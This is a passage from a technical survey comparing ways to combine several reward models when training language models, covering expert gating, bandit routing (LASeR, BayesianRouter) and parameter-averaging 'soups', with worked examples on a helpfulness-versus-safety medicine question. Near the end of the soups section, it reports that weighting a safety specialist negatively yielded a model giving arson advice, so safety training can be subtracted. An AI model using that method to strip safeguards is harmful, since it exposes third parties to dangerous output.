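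P(A beats B) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · σ( rₖ(A) − rₖ(B) )

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) has the same form but uses one gate for both reward experts and policy experts. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) applies a gate only to trained policies.

The choice of loss changes what a weight means. This is again a derivation, now with helpfulness and safety as two experts that have the same invented scores, multiplied by 10. The helpfulness expert predicts a 98% preference for A, and the safety expert predicts 0.2%. The helpfulness weight has to be 0.71 to match a 70% majority for A and 0.30 to match a 30% minority. Each weight is close to the share of labelers who side with helpfulness, which makes it much easier to interpret than ArmoRM's 0.685 and 0.515.

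The drawback appears when the model scores a response, because Wang, Mu and colleagues use the weighted average of the experts' scores, as ArmoRM does. If 55% of labelers prefer A, the fitted weight is about 0.56, which is below the 0.6 that A needs, so B wins even though most labelers prefer A. The average counts the size of each expert's margin between the two responses. One could defend this as giving weight to how much is at stake, but a developer would be wrong to assume that the model follows the majority.

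Naming the experts afterwards can reveal preferences that few people would write down. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues used a language model to summarize the pairs on which each of 20 experts contributed most. One expert favored detailed explanations over refusals, one side of the conflict in the medicine question. Another favored generic, textbook-style exposition over direct answers, and three shared a description about following format constraints exactly. Removing an expert changed the model's choice on only about 1% of that expert's top examples in one dataset and 7% in another, so a decision rarely depended on one expert.

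Wang, Mu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights by hand has the expected effect, a test that ArmoRM's developers did not report. They used a dataset that consists largely of value conflicts, because the preferred response in a pair reverses depending on the stated criterion, such as clarity or creativity. Giving all the weight to the expert associated with a criterion corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly by that criterion. Randomly chosen experts also changed many rankings, so part of the effect comes from differences among the experts.

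In a further test, they froze the experts and refitted only the gate, using 50 examples of each new criterion. Their model, trained with penalties that keep the experts distinct, gained 25.8 points and reached 72.1% accuracy over seven criteria. ArmoRM gained 0.6 points and reached 42.9%. On humor and entertainment, it chose the response that fit the criterion only 14% of the time, both before and after refitting.

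None of ArmoRM's 19 criteria concerns humor, and changing their weights cannot add one. That may not be the whole explanation, because ArmoRM's accuracy did not change on five of the seven criteria. The refitting method may have barely moved ArmoRM's weights, perhaps because the gaps between its scores are so small. Rescaling the scores first would more fairly test how far ArmoRM's tradeoffs can be changed after training.

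## Choosing the reward model during training: LASeR and BayesianRouter

The router in RODOS and the gate in ArmoRM finish learning before the policy starts to train. A developer can instead train the router alongside the policy, based on how the policy's training goes. The router then needs no labeled examples and can adapt as the policy's responses change. But without labels, the developer needs another way to tell whether a choice of reward model was good.

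### The bandit problem

The methods for choosing a reward model during training come from a problem about gambling. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown average payoffs, and learns about a machine only by playing it. Always playing the machine with the best record so far risks missing a better one, while playing all of them equally wastes money on the bad ones. A bandit algorithm is a rule for balancing playing the best machine so far against trying the others. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also gets some information before each play, and which machine is best can depend on that information.

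*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats reward models as the slot machines in a bandit problem and prompts as the context. Its pool has four chat models with 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Qwen1.5, Eurus and OLMo. None of them outputs a score directly, so LASeR scores a response by the log-probability the chat model assigns to it. A response ranks higher if the chat model would have been more likely to write it.

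### How LASeR trains a policy

1. LASeR takes a batch of 16 prompts and runs the policy on them. It averages the policy's internal features at the end of each prompt into one vector, c, which serves as the context.
2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB picks one reward model for the whole batch.
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. LASeR then samples ten pairs of responses per prompt and marks the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen.
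4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. For reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term that makes the chosen response more likely.
5. The bandit's payoff is the negative of this training loss, so a low loss counts as a good result. LASeR rescales the payoff to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with earlier payoffs, and LinUCB updates its record for the reward model it used.

LASeR goes through the training data about ten times. In each pass, the reference model in the DPO loss is the policy from the end of the previous pass.

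LinUCB picks the reward model k with the highest value of

c · θₖ + α √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

The first term is the payoff that LinUCB predicts for this context, using weights θₖ fitted to the model's past payoffs. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant α. The matrix Aₖ records the contexts in which LinUCB has already used the model, so the bonus shrinks as similar batches accumulate.

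Suppose every batch had the same context, α were 1 and the records started at zero. A reward model with 24 uses and an average payoff of 0.6 would have a predicted payoff of 0.58 and a bonus of 0.20, for a total of 0.78. A model with three uses and an average payoff of 0.5 would have a predicted payoff of 0.38 and a bonus of 0.50, for a total of 0.88, so LinUCB would choose it next despite its lower average. If the second model still averaged 0.5 after 15 uses, its total would fall to 0.72 and LinUCB would return to the first.

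### What LASeR gained

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three reasoning datasets: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| How the training pairs got their labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 80.41 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 71.83 |
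| Average of all four scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench | 83.13 | 72.73 | 67.96 | 74.60 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Zephyr only (best on RewardBench) | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Qwen only (best in hindsight) | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the models agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
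| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |

LASeR beats averaging the reward models' scores by 2.67 points, but averaging is a weak baseline here because log-probabilities from different chat models can have different scales. Using the pairs on which the models' rankings agree most avoids that problem and closes two thirds of the gap. The remaining 0.9-point lead comes from StrategyQA and GSM8K. Averaged over five random seeds, LASeR leads by 1.8 points on StrategyQA and 1.3 on GSM8K, well above the standard deviations of at most 0.42, but its 0.25-point lead on MMLU is within the variation between seeds. LASeR also trained in about half the time averaging took, because it runs only one reward model per batch.

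Random selection achieved almost two thirds of LASeR's improvement over the model with no preference training, although it needed 25 passes through the data instead of ten. The classifier, a router that learns everything before training, did no better than random selection.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. With GPT-4o as judge, LASeR's responses beat those of a policy trained with Zephyr alone 56% of the time and those of a policy trained on averaged scores 73% of the time. On mathematics prompts, LASeR picked Qwen about half the time. On creative prompts, it used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. These choices match the models' strengths on RewardBench, even though LASeR was not given their benchmark results. This is good evidence that a bandit can learn which reward models suit which prompts.

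### How much off-the-shelf reward models disagree

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement among the reward models in their pool on pairs of responses to MMLU questions. With Qwen's choices as the reference, Zephyr had an F1 score of 0.77, Eurus 0.58 and OLMo 0.43. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and two models choosing at random would get about 0.5. Qwen and OLMo therefore agreed no more often than chance, although both come from the same leaderboard. MMLU questions have right answers, so most of these disagreements presumably reflect differences in accuracy. Disagreement seemed to be greater on WildChat, where many prompts have no single right answer.

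Reward models can also inherit different values from the language models they are built on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models with the same base model tended to rank the answers alike. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama favored "Freedom".

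*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* extends this test to ten leading reward models and to standard lists of words about agency, such as "success", and relationships, such as "friends". Among the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five about relationships and none about agency, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about agency. A developer who chooses a pool of reward models by leaderboard rank can therefore unintentionally get models that differ in values as well as accuracy.

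The scores are also least reliable when the choice between responses depends most on values. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models' scores tracked human ratings much less closely when responses were of similar quality or when raters disagreed with one another.

### BayesianRouter's head start

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Xinle Wu and Yao Lu report that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They also object that LASeR starts with no knowledge of the reward models and has to use one model for a whole batch, even if the prompts in it need different ones. Their system, BayesianRouter, picks a reward model for each pair of responses and learns in two stages.

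The first stage takes place before training and uses 50,402 pairs with human labels. Wu and Lu ran each of their four reward models on every pair and recorded whether it preferred the same response as the label. A small language model turns the prompt and both responses into a list of features, h, and the router learns a vector eₙ for each reward model n. The product h · eₙ is a score for how reliable that model should be on the pair. Wherever one reward model matched the label and another didn't, training minimizes

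loss = −log σ( h · e(right) − h · e(wrong) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to pairs of reward models instead of pairs of responses. A second, less important part of the loss trains the router to predict whether each reward model will match the label.

The second stage runs while the policy trains and uses Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm. For each reward model, the router keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors. For each new pair, it draws one vector at random from each distribution and picks the reward model whose vector gives the highest predicted payoff. The draws vary widely for a reward model with few past payoffs, so the router sometimes tries it even if its average is low. The payoff again comes from the negative DPO loss, but for the single pair. The router then updates only the distribution of the reward model it used.

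The vectors eₙ from the first stage serve as the starting averages of these distributions. Wu and Lu gave them a variance of 0.02, compared with 1 for the noise in each payoff. If h were a single number equal to 1, the average after n payoffs would be

(50 · starting average + n · average payoff) / (50 + n)

so the head start would count as much as 50 payoffs. A training run on 20,000 prompts produces about 80,000 pairs, so the payoffs could eventually outweigh what the router learned from human labels, at least on common kinds of pairs. The two are also on different scales. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, while only the differences between first-stage scores have a meaning, which makes the balance between them hard to predict.

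### BayesianRouter's results

The four reward models started from Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The Llama and Gemma ones belong to the same series, so if they lean toward agency and relationships respectively, as other Llama and Gemma reward models do, choosing between them based on accuracy also affects which values the policy learns.

The first three columns below show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's. The last two show accuracy. All figures are percentages.

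| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 67.63 | 54.29 |
| Random reward model | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Llama-based reward model only | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.22 | 57.03 |
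| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
| BayesianRouter, first stage only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, second stage only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |

BayesianRouter has the best result in every column, but its leads over the Llama-based reward model are small. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, so a lead of 2.5 points there amounts to two prompts. The consistency across five tests is more convincing than any single result. LASeR did worse than the Llama-based reward model on all five, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments it beat every individual reward model in the pool. Its advantage evidently depends on the pool or the training setup.

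Wu and Lu tested the first stage separately by checking whether the chosen reward model ranked the right response higher. On new pairs from one of the two datasets used to train the router, it did so 90.3% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single reward model. On familiar data, then, routing can handle accuracy gaps well. The next table gives the results for unfamiliar data, 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2. Wu and Lu kept only pairs that at least one reward model got right, so a perfect router would score 100%.

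| | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Staying on topic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based | 75.44 | 59.22 | 78.76 | 85.10 | 75.61 | 77.61 |
| Llama-based | 84.33 | 68.44 | 81.18 | 96.00 | 95.73 | 87.65 |
| Gemma-based | 80.04 | 67.38 | 79.03 | 97.60 | 90.85 | 85.88 |
| Qwen-based | 77.64 | 70.92 | 90.05 | 92.70 | 92.38 | 85.34 |
| Random choice | 79.94 | 65.96 | 82.80 | 92.80 | 87.80 | 84.48 |
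| First-stage router | 84.85 | 65.60 | 86.83 | 96.20 | 92.07 | 87.92 |

Overall, the router beats the Llama-based model by 0.27 points, or about eight pairs. Assigning each domain to its best reward model in hindsight would beat the router in four of the five domains. On precise instructions, the router did slightly worse than choosing at random. On safety, the Gemma-based model alone would have been right 97.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the router. Like other RewardBench results, these don't show how the router handles value conflicts.

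Wu and Lu then tested the second stage in a replay test, where the policy trained on the same 2,939 pairs instead of its own new responses. During normal training, nobody knows whether the labels on new responses are correct, but here Wu and Lu could compare each label with the human one. The full system labeled 88.23% of pairs correctly, compared with 87.92% for the first stage alone, so learning during training led it to label about nine more pairs correctly.

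The second stage alone reached 85.68%, only 1.2 points above random choice. Always using the Llama-based model scored 87.65%, but the second stage didn't learn to do that from feedback based on the training loss. So the training loss is at best a weak signal of which reward model is right.

### What a low training loss rewards

The medicine question shows what else the payoff measures. The helpfulness model prefers the full answer A, and the safety model prefers the cautious answer B. DPO's loss depends on a margin m, the quantity inside σ in its formula, which measures how far training has moved the policy toward A and away from B, relative to the reference model.

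The loss is −log σ(m) if the label favors A and −log σ(−m) if it favors B. When the policy is identical to the reference model, m is 0 and both losses are 0.69, so neither reward model has an advantage. Suppose training has moved the policy toward A, so that m is 1. With β = 1, as in BayesianRouter, the odds of A against B are now 2.7 times what they were in the reference model. A label favoring A now gives a loss of 0.31, and a label favoring B gives 1.31. The helpfulness model gets the lower loss because it agrees with what the policy has already learned, so the router will tend to pick it more often.

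The update rules suggest that an early lead can reinforce itself, though neither paper reports an experiment on this. If the router uses both models equally on questions like this one, their opposing labels keep the margin near 0. But if it uses the helpfulness model a few more times, the margin shifts toward A, the loss on that model's labels falls, and the router chooses it more often. If the router eventually uses the helpfulness model 90% of the time, the margin settles at ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and the losses are about 0.1 for the helpfulness model and 2.3 for the safety model. If the safety model had taken the early lead, the same process would have favored B.

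The initial shift can come from prompts that have nothing to do with medicines. If full answers win on thousands of ordinary prompts, the policy will probably lean toward full answers everywhere. The helpfulness model would then have the advantage on the medicine question before either reward model had labeled it.

The reference model determines how long a shift affects the payoffs. LASeR replaces this model after every pass through the data, which resets all the margins to zero, although LinUCB keeps its record of earlier payoffs. BayesianRouter normally keeps the original model as the reference, so its margins can grow over the whole run, but its first stage makes the early choices less arbitrary because they follow the human labels.

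On reasoning tasks, LASeR's loss also includes a term for the chosen response's probability. This term has no reference model to cancel out the policy's original preferences, so it gives higher payoffs to reward models that choose responses the policy was already likely to write. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a related problem, that the bandit could wrongly favor a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

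They also describe the payoff at one point as the drop in loss, although their formula uses the loss itself. At a margin of 1, a small training step on a label favoring B would reduce its loss about seven times as much as a step on a label favoring A, since DPO's gradient is largest on wrongly ranked pairs. A payoff based on the drop in loss would therefore favor whichever reward model disagreed with the policy. Neither version identifies the better reward model in a value conflict.

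### The case for the payoff

In the conference version of their paper, Wu and Lu acknowledge that the payoff "might implicitly favor" reward models that agree with a flawed policy. They reply that Thompson sampling keeps trying other reward models, whose labels move the policy away from the responses that a flawed reward model scores highly, so that model's loss rises. They add that good reward models tend to be consistent, which makes their labels easier to learn and keeps the loss low.

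Both replies are reasonable when responses can be right or wrong. Suppose several reward models are each right 80% of the time and make different mistakes. Their correct labels reinforce one another and their mistakes partly cancel out, so the policy moves mostly toward correct answers. A reward model that agrees with the policy is then more likely to be right.

One of Wu and Lu's experiments supports this. They tried a payoff that compares the chosen reward model's loss on a pair with the average loss that all four models' labels would give. The payoff is 1 if the chosen model's loss is no higher than the average and 0 otherwise. A pair has only two possible losses, one for each label, so when the reward models disagree, the payoff is 1 if the chosen model's label agrees with the margin and 0 if it doesn't. This payoff measures only agreement with the policy, yet in the replay test it raised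 the second stage's accuracy from 85.68% to 87.72%. Wu and Lu did not adopt it because running every reward model on every pair takes a lot of compute.

In LASeR, Nguyen and colleagues froze a bandit trained on WildChat and used it to train a new policy on the reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.24%, almost the same as the 76.32% with a bandit that kept learning. A frozen bandit can't adjust to the new policy's drift, so most of its benefit must come from something more stable, such as which reward models give useful labels.

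LASeR performed worse when its payoff was based on correct answers instead of the training loss. This payoff is high when the chosen response has the right final answer and the rejected one doesn't. It lowered average accuracy to 73.87%, below random selection. Perhaps it gave the bandit too little information, because it can't distinguish between reward models when both responses are right or both are wrong. LASeR's success doesn't prove that its loss-based payoff finds the reward model with the most correct labels.

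Neither of Wu and Lu's replies applies to a value conflict. In the example above, trying the safety model 10% of the time didn't restore the balance, because the other 90% of labels kept the margin in place. Consistency doesn't show which model to use either, because a helpfulness model that always prefers full answers is as consistent as a safety model that always prefers caution.

### Safety as one more reward model

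Nguyen and colleagues state that LASeR selects reward models without accounting for safety, fairness, bias, or tradeoffs between safety and effectiveness. They suggest that developers could add a classifier for harmful content to the pool, but leave this to future work.

Adding a safety model would be easy, but the bandit could use it at the wrong times because it favors models whose labels give a low loss. It would pick the safety model often where the policy was already cautious, and less often where the policy had drifted toward harmful responses and safety labels were most needed.

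LASeR's batches create another difficulty. In its WildChat experiments, each batch contains prompts of one category, such as factual questions or creative writing. The medicine question would probably be in a factual batch and supply ten of the 160 pairs that determine the payoff. Which reward model labeled it would therefore depend largely on the other 15 prompts, even if none of them involved danger.

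Neither paper tests a pool of reward models with opposing criteria, or measures how often the trained policies refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. BayesianRouter's safety column measures the accuracy of the chosen reward models, which is weak evidence of how a policy would behave after training. Accuracy was stable across Nguyen and colleagues' five seeds, but two policies with the same accuracy in mathematics could respond to the medicine question differently.

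A developer could test whether the bandit's early choices have a lasting effect by training several policies with one helpfulness model and one safety model in the pool. The developer would force the bandit to start with the helpfulness model in half of the runs and the safety model in the other half. If early choices had a lasting effect, the finished policies' refusal rates would differ between the two groups.

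Both systems can log every choice, and Nguyen and colleagues published how often LASeR used each reward model on different kinds of prompts. But these logs are harder to interpret than one from RODOS because the router changes during training. The same question could go to the helpfulness model in one pass and the safety model in the next, even if nobody changed a setting.

### Routing without the training loss

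A language model can also choose the reward model from written descriptions. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that finds reward models online, writes checking programs for tasks such as mathematics, and picks one of these tools for each prompt. They tested its choices among 50 leading reward models on about 400 questions from RewardBench 2. With GPT-5.1 making the choices, the selected reward model was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 93.5% for a perfect choice. On safety, the agent scored 96.2% and the best single model 97.1%, a difference of one question.

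This choice doesn't depend on the policy's drift, and a developer could write priorities into the agent's instructions, such as using a safety model for any question about doses. However, the agent relies on what developers write about their own reward models, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that outdated or misleading descriptions could cause it to choose poorly.

Uncertainty is another possible signal. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, Xu et al. (2025) send a pair to a stronger, more expensive judge only when the usual reward model is uncertain which response is better. This worked significantly better than sending random pairs to the judge at the same cost. But this method would often miss value conflicts, because a helpfulness model can be highly confident that A is the more helpful answer to the medicine question.

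A developer could keep the advantages of a bandit by using it only among reward models for the same criterion, which disagree mostly because some are more accurate than others. One bandit would choose among several helpfulness models and another among several safety models. The two chosen models' scores would then be combined using a weight the developer has written down. This requires two reward models per response instead of one, and their scores have to be on comparable scales, but the bandits would no longer determine how much safety counts against helpfulness.

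## Mixing trained models instead of scores: rewarded soups

A developer who uses a written weight must choose it before training and train the policy again to change it. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) moved this choice to after training in *Rewarded soups*. They train one policy for each reward model and then average the policies' parameters, using coefficients that anyone who has the policies can change without further training.

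### One training run per reward

The standard alternative is multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a separate policy for each weighting of the rewards. With two rewards, covering every weighting in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs. With five rewards, it takes 1,001. A rewarded soup needs only one run per reward:

1. The developer starts from one pretrained model that already follows instructions and trains a copy of it against each reward model. These copies are the specialists.
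2. The developer averages the specialists' parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with coefficients λ that are never negative and sum to one.
3. The developer tries many sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keeps the set that best satisfies the user's preferences.

The average is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run than one specialist. In *Evolutionary Soups*, which built on the method in August 2026, training the specialists for an assistant with three rewards took 77 GPU-hours, while training a policy for each of 21 weightings took 509.

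### Two hypotheses and a lemma

Averaging parameters could easily fail, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that reversing the signs of an attention layer's query and key matrices doesn't change the network's behavior. But averaging the reversed network with the original sets both matrices to zero, so the layer can no longer distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones. Starting every specialist from the same pretrained model makes such mismatches unlikely, because their parameters stay close together.

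Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses.

- **Linear mode connectivity:** on every reward, the averaged policy scores at least as well as the average of the specialists' scores. If the specialists score 0.9 and 0.5 for helpfulness, their equal average should score at least 0.7.
- **Pareto optimality:** the averaged policies cover the whole Pareto front, so some set of coefficients reaches each point on it.

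The second hypothesis implies a lemma that if a user's preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, some set of coefficients gives the best attainable policy for that user. This follows because the best policy for a weighted sum lies on the Pareto front and, under the hypothesis, the averages reach every point there. The lemma may therefore fail if the hypothesis is false.

Rame and colleagues prove results close to both hypotheses only for a simplified case, in which each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters with a single peak. If each reward falls from its peak equally fast in every direction, the best policy is exactly a weighted average of the specialists. The coefficients are proportional to μᵢηᵢ, where μᵢ is the user's weight on reward i and ηᵢ is how steeply that reward falls. If reward 1 falls three times as steeply as reward 2, the best coefficients for a user who weights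 the two rewards equally are 0.75 and 0.25.

If the steepness also varies by direction, one coefficient can't suit every parameter. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction. For equal preferences and specialists with equal leads on their own rewards, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

(M − 1)² / (4(M − 1)² + 16M)

of that lead. This is about 3% when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. Treating rewards as quadratic is reasonable when the specialists' parameters stay close together. For real language models, though, both hypotheses rest on experiments.

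### What the LLaMA experiments tested

Rame and colleagues used PPO to train adapters for LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. Their tasks included summarizing Reuters news and Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. The table compares fronts by hypervolume, which here means the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

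| | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soup's area is 8% larger than multi-objective RLHF's on news and 1% smaller on Reddit. That is a good result for two training runs, but it doesn't prove that the soup is Pareto optimal, because the true front is unknown.

The coefficient also visibly changed the text. For an article about vigilantes in Malawi, the completeness specialist wrote that mobs were killing suspected vampires and that the UN had declared no-go zones. The faithfulness specialist wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The averaged models in between produced readable text that mostly lost detail as the weight on faithfulness grew. But these outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about whether long answers stay coherent.

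In the assistant experiment, all four reward models scored answers on whether they were adequate, even though the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models differed in architecture and training, so their disagreements probably came mostly from differences in accuracy rather than a conflict between values. None of the LLaMA experiments traded off a helpfulness reward against a safety reward.

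### How mixing policies can favor a compromise

The medicine question shows what mixing can do that routing can't. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the full answer A, the cautious answer B or the balanced answer C, and β is 0.1. The best policy for each reward multiplies these probabilities by e^(reward/β), as in the derivation of DPO. The table shows the two specialists this produces from the invented scores used earlier, and two ways of combining them.

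| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Safety specialist | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| One specialist picked at random | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| Specialists' probabilities multiplied, equal weights | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The last row comes from raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling them to sum to one. This adds the rewards in the exponents, so it gives exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced. C becomes the most likely response because both specialists give it a moderate probability, though neither gives it the highest. A router that picks one specialist would produce C only 27% of the time.

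Shi and colleagues multiply the specialists' probabilities one token at a time, so they have to run every specialist for each response. Averaging the specialists' parameters approximates this with less computation. Rame and colleagues show that parameter averaging comes close to averaging the networks' outputs when the specialists' parameters are close together. If those outputs are the raw scores from which a language model computes its probabilities, averaging them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

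### Where averaging fails

The approximation gets worse as the rewards move the specialists further apart, and Rame and colleagues expect less favorable results when rewards are fully opposed. In image captioning, they found that multi-objective training outperformed the soup when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others. In image generation, they combined two rewards for beauty with one for avoiding unsafe images. The safety reward tended to favor low-quality images, and multi-objective training again outperformed the soup. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards may move the specialists too far apart for linear mode connectivity to hold, and that such rewards also make M larger.

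Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example that can be worked out by hand. A model has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at the two peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best point is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. Averaging the specialists equally gives (2, 0), with an average reward of −3.5. The best coefficients put about 0.71 on the second specialist and raise the average reward to −2.86. These coefficients differ from the user's stated weights and still don't reach the best point.

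Xie and colleagues address this by training each specialist on a mixture that favors one reward. In the example, one specialist trains on 60% of r₁ and 40% of r₂, and the other on the reverse. An equally weighted average of the two models scores within 0.001 of the best possible reward. The developer again has to choose a mixture before training, but the choice matters less than in multi-objective RLHF because users can still adjust the average afterward. Xie and colleagues choose the mixture using short trial runs.

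Shi and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond toy examples with quadratic rewards. With the usual KL penalty, sometimes no average of the specialists' parameters gives the best policy. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are, but their experiments suggest that the shortfall can matter. They trained specialists from Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Multiplying the specialists' probabilities beat averaging their parameters on every pair of rewards, and by 12.8% overall when all three rewards had equal weight. For harmlessness against humor, retraining on the weighted sum did better than either.

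They also tried weights outside the normal range, with 5 on helpfulness and −4 on safety. The averaged model answered a question about arson by repeating the word "Start". Multiplying probabilities instead produced enthusiastic advice on setting the fire. Someone with both specialists can therefore use the safety specialist to make a model more dangerous, by subtracting what the safety training added.

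### The argument for choosing afterward

Rame and colleagues also make a political case for their method. Fixing the weights before training means "shifting the responsibility to the engineers", who must guess which tradeoffs people will want. The comparisons behind the rewards often come from a small group of paid workers, mostly in the United States, whose preferences then apply to everyone. Choosing the coefficients afterward would let the people affected see the tradeoff and change it, and could serve groups whose preferences a single compromise ignores.

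This has some merit, because the coefficient is one explicit number whose effects can be tested in minutes. If a developer released a helpfulness specialist and a safety specialist, anyone with a suitable computer could try a different balance between them, which outsiders couldn't do with Llama 2's threshold.

But someone still has to choose the coefficient, and it can be hard to interpret. In Xie and colleagues' example, equal preferences required a coefficient of 0.71. Rame and colleagues found in image captioning that setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights came close to the best result, but their quadratic analysis shows why this isn't reliable. A user who moves a slider to "50% safety" gets an equal mix of two sets of parameters, which may not give safety half the weight.

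Searching for the coefficient on validation prompts avoids this problem, but the result depends on which prompts the developer chooses. Suppose a user cares equally about helpfulness and safety, and the developer tests the coefficients on ordinary requests for recipes and travel tips. Almost every response will be safe, so the search will give more weight to the helpfulness specialist. A validation set full of questions about medicines and weapons, which most users would never see, could give the same user a much more cautious model.

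Engineers also decide which rewards get a specialist, how long each specialist trains and how large its KL penalty is. A user who cares about privacy can't give it any weight if the engineers didn't train a specialist for it.

The argument for user choice is also weaker for safety than for style. If short answers leave out too much, the user who asked for them is worse off, but instructions for breaking into a computer network harm other people. Rame and colleagues acknowledge risks of personalization, such as reinforced biases and a more polarized public, and endorse it "within bounds". Those bounds involve a tradeoff that the user doesn't control, so a developer or regulator would still have to set and defend them.

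### Personalized Soups

A few months later, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the idea to preferences that users state in words. They defined three dimensions with two opposite options each:

- **Expertise:** suitable for a primary school pupil, or only for a PhD student in the field
- **Informativeness:** concise, or complete with background
- **Style:** friendly and funny, or unfriendly

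They trained one policy for each of the six options, with GPT-4 choosing the better response in each training pair. A simulated user picked one option from each of the three dimensions, and the system averaged the three matching policies. There were eight possible combinations. The main comparison was a single policy trained on all eight, with the preferences written into the prompt.

On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the soup in 53% of direct comparisons, excluding ties, but human judges preferred it in only 44%. GPT-4 had also labeled the training data, so the human result deserves more weight. Both GPT-4 and the human judges did prefer the soup to a conventionally trained policy, by 55% to 45%.

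The soup's clearest advantage is how little extra training a new preference takes. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of preference combinations rose to 16. The soup needed only two new policies, while the competing method had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soup won 59% of comparisons.

No simulated user asked for opposite options at once, although Jang and colleagues describe the preferences as conflicting. The system therefore never averaged the primary school policy with the PhD policy. An answer that is concise, expert and friendly is much easier to produce than one that is both complete and cautious about a dangerous dose, so the experiment provides little evidence about strongly opposed rewards. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the available preferences themselves and that real users may want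 others.

### A gate at every layer

A rewarded soup uses the same coefficients for every prompt. *Evolutionary Soups* lets them vary with the prompt, as ArmoRM's weights do, because safety matters more on some prompts than on others. The paper adds that different layers of the network may need different mixtures. The method is also meant to reach tradeoffs that training on a weighted sum of rewards can miss.

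To measure how much reward is lost by fixing the coefficients, the experimenters tried many mixtures on each prompt and recorded the best one for a given set of preferences. For a user who cared equally about helpfulness and safety, the best mixtures raised the weighted reward by 12.4% compared with coefficients equal to those preferences. The largest gain, on a summarization task, was 24.7%. These figures probably overstate what a better tradeoff can achieve, because picking the best of many responses to each prompt helps regardless of the user's preferences. On the same summarization task, the gain was 19% even for a user who cared about only one reward and so had no tradeoff to improve.

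The proposed system keeps the specialists as adapters on a shared model and freezes them. At each layer, a small gate reads the network's internal features h and sets the coefficients:

output = F(h) + λ₁(h) · Δ₁(h) + λ₂(h) · Δ₂(h) + …

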